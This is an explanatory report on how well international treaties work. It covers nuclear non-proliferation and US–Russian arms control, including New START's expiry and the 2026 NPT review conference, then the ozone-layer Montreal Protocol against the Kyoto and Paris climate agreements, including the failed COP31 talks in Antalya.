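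They also point to the much larger number of countries where nothing dramatic happens. According to Shorouk's *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, the IAEA reached conclusions for 179 states for 2025 and had about 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under its safeguards. Most of those states probably never wanted a bomb, so their clean records are weak evidence that inspections deter states from building one. The agency's own glossary describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify. But the checks may have reassured those states about their neighbours.

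Inspections can continue during a war. The agency could still draw its usual conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. Ukraine wanted the inspectors there, which probably mattered more than any rule.

Referring a country to the Security Council can remain useful even if the Council does not act. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and the Assad government refused for years to explain what had stood there. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, but the Council took no action. Assad fell in December 2024, and Farrey (2026, *Syria*) told the Board that the new authorities had taken significant steps to help the IAEA resolve the questions it had been asking for fifteen years.

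## Have nuclear treaties limited the spread and number of weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and the number of warheads worldwide has fallen by more than 80% since the mid-1980s. Treaties contributed to both results, but so did alliances, threats and the end of the Cold War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate agreements.

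### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT has different rules for two classes of member. A country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and has no deadline for giving up its weapons. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already have it. Article VI commits all members "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. TIME's *The Nonproliferation Treaty* called the hope behind that clause "barely even a dream".

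Violations of the treaty are much easier to identify among countries without nuclear weapons, which plainly break it if they build a bomb. A nuclear-weapon state can keep its arsenal for decades and maintain that it is still willing to negotiate, because Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. Many countries called the arrangement unfair from the start, and Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

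The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and strengthened the conferences that review it every five years. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up some leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse unless the nuclear-armed members disarmed. Any member may still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

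### From Kennedy's warning to nine nuclear powers

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that by the 1970s there might be "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time and only five more have them now, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

The difference between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty prevented. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he had reason to stress the danger because he was defending his efforts to ban nuclear tests. Two of the five newcomers also acquired weapons too early for the NPT to stop them. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature.

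India, Pakistan and South Africa built their weapons later, while they were outside the NPT. Of the countries that joined, only North Korea went on to test a bomb. The members' record is very good, but that could be because the countries that wanted bombs refused to join, rather than because the treaty had an effect.

### Did joining the treaty make a difference?

Researchers call this difficulty a selection problem, because countries choose whether to join. For example, a treaty that influences nobody might be open to 100 countries, of which 20 want a bomb. The 80 that don't want one all join, and so do four of the 20 that do. If half of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, inside and outside the treaty alike, that makes eight of the 16 non-members (50%) but only two of the 84 members (about 2%). Members would look far more restrained even though the treaty had changed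 nothing.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They first reviewed 13 statistical studies. Six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study worked.

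Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were very similar on this and other measures, except that one country had joined the treaty and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that membership had a significant effect on whether countries acquired weapons.

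Matching removes the selection problem only if researchers can measure what makes countries want a bomb. Governments have strong reasons to hide that desire, so a country that secretly wanted weapons may have looked like one that did not. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Smaller differences could still exaggerate the treaty's effect if countries that wanted bombs tended to stay out. Some that wanted bombs, including Iraq and Libya, did join, which would bias the estimate in the other direction.

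The data are also limited, because few countries have ever built a bomb and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended. Reclassifying a handful of cases can therefore change the findings. The study is reasonable evidence that the treaty reduced the number of weapons programmes, but its figures are not a precise measure of how much.

The treaty could plausibly have had this effect in several ways. Inspections make a secret programme riskier, and companies that run nuclear power stations may press their government not to endanger their supplies. Joining can also constrain later governments. For example, Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the Shah, and the leaders who took over after the 1979 revolution would have attracted suspicion if they had left.

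### Alliances, pressure, export controls and cost

Many of the countries best able to build a bomb, including West Germany and Japan, had less need of one because the United States had promised to defend them. But Britain and France built their own weapons even though they were American allies, and Sweden, which explored building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, gave up the idea without joining an alliance.

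American pressure stopped some weapons programmes that the NPT had not. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but continued to work secretly towards a weapon, and the United States made it end the programme in 1988 after a Taiwanese nuclear official defected. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea to abandon a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Both governments depended on the United States for their defence, so they had much more to lose by defying it than North Korea did.

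The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the two superpowers colluded, each keeping its own allies from getting the bomb. That helps explain why Cold War rivals wrote the NPT together. CSIS objects that the treaty outlasted the Cold War, and that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after that war ended. But Argentina and Brazil are weak evidence for the treaty, because they had agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, several years before either joined.

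Export controls have mostly delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common restrictions. Pakistan evaded them with centrifuge designs that one of its engineers had taken from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

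Expense is only part of the reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries could afford a bomb and have the scientists to build one, while Pakistan and North Korea built theirs despite being poor. Most governments would be hurt more by lost trade, sanctions and damaged alliances, which depend partly on the NPT. When a government has promised not to build a bomb, others have a better reason to punish it for trying. The treaty probably had much of its effect by making this pressure easier to justify, which is one reason nobody can neatly separate its effect from those of other causes.

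### How the superpowers counted their weapons

The NPT does not cap any country's arsenal, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits between themselves. The main agreements were those reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START).

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
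|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | Satellites |
| INF, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which both sides had to destroy | Satellites, visits to bases, and inspectors stationed outside one missile plant in each country |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under agreed counting rules | Satellites, visits to bases, and shared data from missile tests |
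| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, regular exchanges of data, and up to 18 inspections a year |

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. No inspectors had to enter either country, which made the deal much easier for Moscow to accept.

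But SALT I's launcher limit did not restrict how many warheads each missile could carry. An American Minuteman III could carry three, each aimed at a different target, from a single silo. Both governments complied with the limit but fitted more warheads to their missiles, so the agreement did little to reduce the number of weapons they could fire. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for about fourteen years after the agreement.

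The INF Treaty went further because Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the kind of foreign inspectors that Stalin had refused. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched, but they could keep the nuclear explosives from the warheads. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

START I counted warheads largely by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads actually on it. The hosts removed the missile's nose cone and covered the warheads so inspectors could count them without learning how they worked.

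Under a simpler rule, each bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that each country had about 1,700 deployed long-range warheads. Partly because of the bomber rule, these estimates don't imply that either country broke the limit of 1,550.

### Why arsenals fell, and why they may grow again

The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. By January 2026 it had an estimated 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that publishes an annual count.

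Treaties can explain only part of this decline. None of the agreements in the table required either side to dismantle its warheads. In 1991 President George H.W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, with no treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, and Moscow could no longer afford its forces. Better relations probably made both the treaties and the cuts possible.

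Still, the treaties, unlike announcements, let each side see that the other was cutting its long-range forces, so neither had to plan for the worst. Both countries also have stored warheads that they could put on existing missiles fairly quickly, so New START's limits may have restrained them even when they were not building much.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States was helping Ukraine, though both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President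 Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

The United States argues that a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that New START did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. But even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. China has little reason to accept a limit that would freeze it so far behind, nor does the United States have much reason to offer it equality. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

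These disagreements had not led to negotiations by late November. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

SIPRI's total of 12,187 warheads includes retired ones waiting for dismantlement. The number in military stockpiles for potential use rose by roughly 130 in a year, to about 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than new ones enter service, and that may soon change.

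Part of the increase reflects new information about Russia's forces, not new weapons. Such revisions may become more common because, when New START expired, outsiders lost the official data they had used to check their estimates. France and Britain have also stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

### The review conference of 2026

Three months after New START expired, NPT members met in New York to review the treaty. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without one, and members had never before failed to agree three times in a row.

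These conferences work by consensus, so a few countries can block a text that nearly everyone else would accept. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. In 2026 the main dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected this wording and complained that the draft no longer included a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

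The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had removed one contested passage after another in the hope of a deal. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft left out a call for a successor to New START, criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, and any mention of North Korea's weapons. When he saw that even this version would fail, he did not put it forward, so no government had to block it in public.

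Several analysts see the failure as a sign that the treaty is decaying. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, puts much of the blame on the five recognised nuclear powers, which forced out language that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) predicts that many other countries will conclude that the five care only about stopping others from getting the bomb. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, argues that the treaty cannot manage without agreed documents, because it draws its strength from political support, which repeated failures wear away.

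Others think the treaty can survive this. Emmanuelle Maitre, in the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026), points out that nearly all members still carry out their obligations, and that most were ready to accept a final text that neglected their priorities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting a single regional dispute take over the conference. Wunderlich and Bandarra (2026), in *When the cornerstone cracks*, take a middle position, considering a sudden collapse unlikely but expecting governments to do more of their work outside the treaty, as many did in 2017 when they negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

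The history of the conferences supports the calmer view of the missing document itself, because whether a conference produced a text has been a poor guide to what governments did about their weapons. Members reached consensus in 1985, when arsenals were close to their peak, and failed to in 2015, when arsenals were less than a quarter of that size. In 2010 they agreed on a 64-point action plan but then made limited progress on it.

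It is harder to judge whether slow disarmament will eventually drive countries out of the treaty. Countries without the bomb have complained about Article VI for more than fifty years, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most apparently value the assurance that their neighbours will not build bombs, whatever the nuclear powers do. But resentment can lead countries that stay to reject further commitments. Brazil, for example, has refused to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

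If alliances did as much to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons as the Cold War cases suggest, doubts about American protection may be a more immediate danger than another failed conference. SIPRI reports that in 2025 several European governments, including Germany's, showed interest in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. These governments wanted an ally's weapons to protect them and were not planning to build their own.

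## Why has a treaty worked for the ozone layer but not for greenhouse gases?

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Nearly every country has also joined the climate treaties, yet greenhouse gas emissions remain near record levels. This is partly because the ozone-destroying chemicals were much easier to replace than coal and oil. The ozone treaty also made it expensive to stay out, which no climate treaty has done.

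### What governments agreed in Montreal

The ozone layer, 15 to 30 km above the ground, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would gradually destroy it. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a loss that became known as the ozone hole.

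Only a couple of dozen companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 it stopped fighting a treaty, backed international limits and stepped up its work on substitutes. It had a commercial motive, since it could charge more for new chemicals than for CFCs.

The Protocol limits each country's "consumption", defined as production plus imports minus exports. Governments therefore had to monitor a few factories and ports, and could ignore the millions of refrigerators. Rich countries first promised to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Members can speed up the schedule for a chemical the Protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds even the countries that opposed it, though in practice they have decided by consensus.

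The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries about ten extra years to comply. In 1990 rich countries also agreed to pay into a Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out, both joined within two years.

Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty and stop importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. A company therefore could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member and exporting back to members. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement.

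The treaty's formal procedure for handling violations is much weaker. According to the political scientist David Victor, it could deal only with fairly minor ones, and the stronger penalties came from outside the Protocol. For example, when Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, it needed money from a separate body, the Global Environment Facility, which could require a plan to stop production as a condition of aid.

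### What has happened to the ozone layer

Levels of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. About 230 scientists contributed to the UN's most recent full assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world.

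Recovery takes so long because the chemicals persist, and one common CFC lasts for more than a century. Ozone is recovering over Antarctica and in the upper stratosphere, but the scientists had low confidence that the total amount overhead had begun to recover elsewhere. Weather also causes large changes from year to year. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. If chemical levels had been the same as in 2000, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger than the actual 10.5 million, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

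CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The 2022 assessment estimates that cutting them and similar chemicals will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century, compared with a scenario in which emissions kept growing by 3% to 3.5% a year. But the assessment itself calls that scenario extreme, and some cuts would have happened without a treaty, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

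One exemption in the Protocol offers a rough test of its effect. Factories may use unlimited amounts of the controlled chemicals as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals (Reimann et al., 2026). Negotiators expected this use to decline and very little of the material to escape. But Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% of the material now escapes, rather than the assumed 0.5%. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. By contrast, use of the controlled chemicals almost vanished where the treaty limited it, as in spray cans and refrigerators. The comparison is not exact, because feedstocks serve different markets.

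Scientists can also check compliance by sampling the air, without needing permission to enter factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no new production. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. But the monitoring network has too many gaps to identify all the sources of another gas, HFC-23, whose emissions are up to eight times larger than expected.

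HFC-23 is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of chemicals that replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to amend it to cover HFCs, with a schedule that should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

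Countries have been readier to promise HFC cuts than to fund them. Experts estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion from the Multilateral Fund in 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

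### Why large coalitions fall apart

In the pollution example in the first section, a treaty worked if somebody fined anyone who broke it. Barrett (1994) studied what countries can achieve when nobody outside the treaty can enforce it. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that when many countries shared the resource, a self-enforcing treaty could improve little on having none.

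A simple version of his argument has 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country cuts on its own, because it would pay 10 to gain 3. But countries in a coalition also count the benefits to other members. Each country's cut is worth 9 to a coalition of three, which is less than the cost of 10, but 12 to a coalition of four. Four is therefore the smallest coalition whose members will cut.

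Checking whether this coalition is stable takes two steps.

| Decision | If it does not move | If it moves |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four members considers leaving | 4 × 3 − 10 = 2 | 0, because the other three stop cutting |
| An outsider considers becoming the fifth member | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 |

The member stays and the outsider remains outside, so a coalition of four is stable. A coalition of five is unstable because if one member left, the remaining four would still find it worthwhile to cut, and the leaver's gain would rise from 5 to 12.

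Each cut adds 100 × 3 − 10 = 290 to the world's total gain. The stable treaty produces four cuts, for a gain of 1,160, which is only 4% of the 29,000 possible with 100 cuts.

The other 99 countries could threaten to stop cutting emissions if any country left. If they all meant it, nobody would leave. But once a country had left, carrying out the threat would reduce each remaining member's gain from 287 to zero, so they would do better to keep cutting. Real governments face a similar difficulty, since burning more coal to punish a country for leaving a climate treaty would hurt them as well.

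Changing the numbers can make a much larger coalition stable, but only by making the treaty less valuable. Suppose a cut still costs 10 but gives each country only 0.11. A coalition then needs 91 members before a cut is worth making, and a coalition of that size is stable. But each cut now adds only 1 to the world's total gain, so full cooperation would be worth just 100. A treaty with nearly universal membership may therefore require very little of its members.

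### What trade limits change

Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 0.2 for every member. With *m* members, an outsider gets 3*m* − 0.2*m*. If it joined, it would get 3(*m* + 1) − 10, or 3*m* − 7. Joining is better when 0.2*m* is greater than 7, so when there are more than 35 members.

| Existing members | Gain from staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
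| 4 | 11.2 | 5 |
| 20 | 56 | 53 |
| 35 | 98 | 98 |
| 36 | 100.8 | 101 |
| 99 | 277.2 | 290 |

A coalition of four is still stable, but a coalition of all 100 countries is now stable too. Once membership passes 35, each new member makes staying out worse for the rest. Reaching 35 is difficult because the early members would do better by waiting.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. No government had to begin the cuts, or give up trade with non-members, until the countries with the biggest markets had joined. This condition was easier to meet than a threshold of 35 identical countries, because a few rich economies used most of the world's CFCs.

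The effect of the trade limits is hard to measure. They have applied to very few countries for long, which could mean that the threat persuaded countries to join the treaty or that they would have joined anyway. The Multilateral Fund began at about the same time and gave poorer countries another reason to join. The trade limits probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992 and had few other reasons to hurry.

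The example also leaves out what trade restrictions cost the members that impose them. The ozone treaty's members lost little by refusing to buy refrigerators from a few small economies. A similar ban for carbon would cover much of world trade, because factories use fossil fuels to make almost everything.

### American interests

The countries in Barrett's example are identical, but the United States had an unusually strong interest in protecting the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, its benefits would have been worth over $1 trillion. That was more than the cost, so in Barrett's model it had no reason to free ride.

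The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that this was true well beyond the United States, and that the early cuts in CFCs were roughly what countries would have made voluntarily. Their argument seriously challenges the idea that the treaty solved a free-rider problem. It applies best to the first years and to rich countries, and is less able to explain why China and India gave up CFCs, since both had refused to without help.

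The United States supported the ozone treaty but rejected the one on greenhouse gases. Ronald Reagan welcomed the Montreal Protocol after the Senate had approved it unanimously, while George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol as a serious threat to the economy. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019), attributes much of the difference to each treaty's costs and benefits for the country. Estimates from around 2000 suggested that the United States would pay far more under Kyoto than it got back, partly because developing countries had no targets. These estimates depend heavily on how much weight they give to future generations and to people abroad, but they were the ones American politicians were hearing.

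### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emissions limits for rich and former communist countries. Together they were to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no limits, on the grounds that they had caused less of the problem and were poorer. In July 1997, before the text was finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against accepting a treaty on those terms. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate for approval.

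Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to cut an extra 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne of excess. But countries had not yet negotiated their targets for that period, so one facing this penalty could ask for a looser target or refuse to take one. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and faced no penalty. Japan and Russia stayed but accepted no targets for the second period.

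All 36 countries that took part fully in the first period complied, though nine of them had to buy credits to cover emissions above their limits. As Russia's case in the first section showed, compliance may be weak evidence that a treaty works. Several economists have therefore tried to estimate what emissions would have been without the protocol.

Nada Maamoun, in *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019), estimated that Kyoto reduced the emissions of participating countries by about 7%. She compared countries that had targets with a weighted combination of countries that did not, giving more weight to those whose emissions had earlier followed a similar path. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used a related method in 2017 and found little evidence of any effect.

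A country's emissions can also fall at home while its imports cause more emissions abroad. In 2012 Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto had cut domestic emissions in countries with targets by about 7%, close to Maamoun's figure, but had not reduced the emissions from what those countries consumed. They were importing more of their carbon-intensive goods from countries without targets. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade to prevent this kind of shift, but Kyoto had no such limits.

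Even if Maamoun's estimate is right and no emissions moved abroad, the targets reduced global carbon dioxide emissions by only about 2%, because the countries that had them produced about a quarter of the total. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

### Paris and its pledges

Governments tried to replace Kyoto with a wider treaty at Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. China and India would not accept binding limits, and the US Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that bound the United States but not China and India. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided this problem by letting each country set its own target. Countries must submit a new pledge every five years, but the agreement does not oblige them to meet it.

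The Paris Agreement relies on publicity instead of penalties. Governments report on their emissions every two years, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years all members assess their collective progress, which is supposed to encourage stronger pledges. A committee can discuss a country's failure to report, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-punitive". In Barrett's example, all 100 countries could join such a treaty because it would not make any of them pay the 10.

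Many governments missed the September 2025 deadline for updated climate plans. Only 64 had submitted one by November, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Russia and Turkey submitted pledges that appeared weaker than their existing policies.

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm by 2100, compared with the time before industrialisation.

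| UNEP report | If current policies continue | If countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

The 2025 improvement in projected warming under the pledges was smaller than it looks. Changes in UNEP's method accounted for 0.1 °C of it, and the coming American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1 °C, so the new pledges had "barely moved the needle", according to the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The outlook worsened in 2026 because the United States had left and UNEP had revised its figures for past emissions upwards, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

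The gap between what countries promise and what their policies will deliver narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP stopped counting the pledge that the United States had withdrawn. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports little other progress.

Members of the Paris Agreement promised to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed this limit by more than 0.1 °C, though temperatures could come back down by 2100. To keep the excess as small as possible, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%. Emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes, too close to the previous year's figure for UNEP to tell whether they had stopped growing.

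### How much did Paris cause?

UNEP says the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Shortly before the Paris conference, UNEP expected about 3 to 3.5°C of warming even if countries kept the pledges they had just made. Projections have fallen since then.

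It is much harder to show that the agreement caused the improvement. Nearly every country joined, so there is no good comparison group like the one Maamoun used for Kyoto. Countries also chose their own targets, and many may have promised only what they were already planning to do. UNEP is part of the UN system that produced the agreement, so it has some reason to take a generous view.

Still, the Paris Agreement may have influenced plans that governments appeared to adopt on their own. It gave ministries a regular deadline to produce a plan, and gave campaigners and investors an official target to quote. These effects are plausible but would be very difficult to separate from those of falling prices and domestic politics. The record since 2015 is consistent with the agreement having helped somewhat or having made little difference.

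### The United States leaves and Antalya fails

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump began the second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. The United States had promised to cut its emissions by at least 61% from their 2005 level by 2035, and had cut them by about 17% when it abandoned the target.

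In the same month, Trump announced that the United States would also leave the UNFCCC, the 1992 treaty on which Paris is based. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, and it may be harder to reverse than leaving Paris. Biden was able to rejoin Paris with a signature, but the Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president would need a new two-thirds vote to return. A country faces no penalty under either treaty for leaving it.

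The UNFCCC's members hold a conference, or COP, nearly every year. The 31st, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026. Delegates agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News, including rules for international carbon markets and the future of a fund that helps poor countries adapt. But they could not agree on an overall political statement, the proposed Antalya Pact. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reported that this was the first COP since Copenhagen in 2009 that failed to adopt its main decision.

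The main dispute was over fossil fuels. The 2023 conference in Dubai had called for a transition away from them, and more than 130 countries wanted to repeat that call. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger wording. The final draft set goals for electricity and for capturing carbon dioxide from chimneys, but did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it.

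Officials from the Turkish presidency gave a different account of the deadlock, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade. India complained that the draft did not identify which countries had caused most of the past emissions, and that rich countries had been unwilling to discuss money. The Indian magazine Down To Earth quotes Sehr Raheja, of a research group in Delhi, who also described finance as central to the deadlock.

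Trade is sensitive in climate talks partly because the EU has begun charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods. This is the closest climate policy has come to the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but the EU introduced the charge alone, and it applies to members of the Paris Agreement as well as to outsiders. China and India regard it as protectionism. When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon in 2012, opposition from China and the United States forced it to retreat, and the new charge could face similar pressure.

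COP31 in Antalya ended without a climate deal. Ani Dasgupta, who runs the World Resources Institute, called this "a failure of political leadership, not a failure of the Paris Agreement", according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*. He is partly right, since national pledges and reporting continue without the deal, which would not have committed any country to a particular cut. But the rules of the talks also contributed. UNFCCC members have never agreed on a voting procedure, so they need consensus, and a few oil producers can block wording that most countries want. Saudi Arabia and Russia also objected to a decision on the programme for cutting emissions, and talks on the programme ended without one, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

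### Can cheap technology do the job?

Some people think the treaties' failures matter less than they seem to, because clean technology is now cheap. Yamide Dagnet of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, contrasted the result of COP31 in Antalya with clean energy progress "driven by economics, security and health concerns", according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*. The Nation (Thailand) attributes the lower warming projection of 2025 to the rapid spread of solar panels and electric cars in China and Europe.

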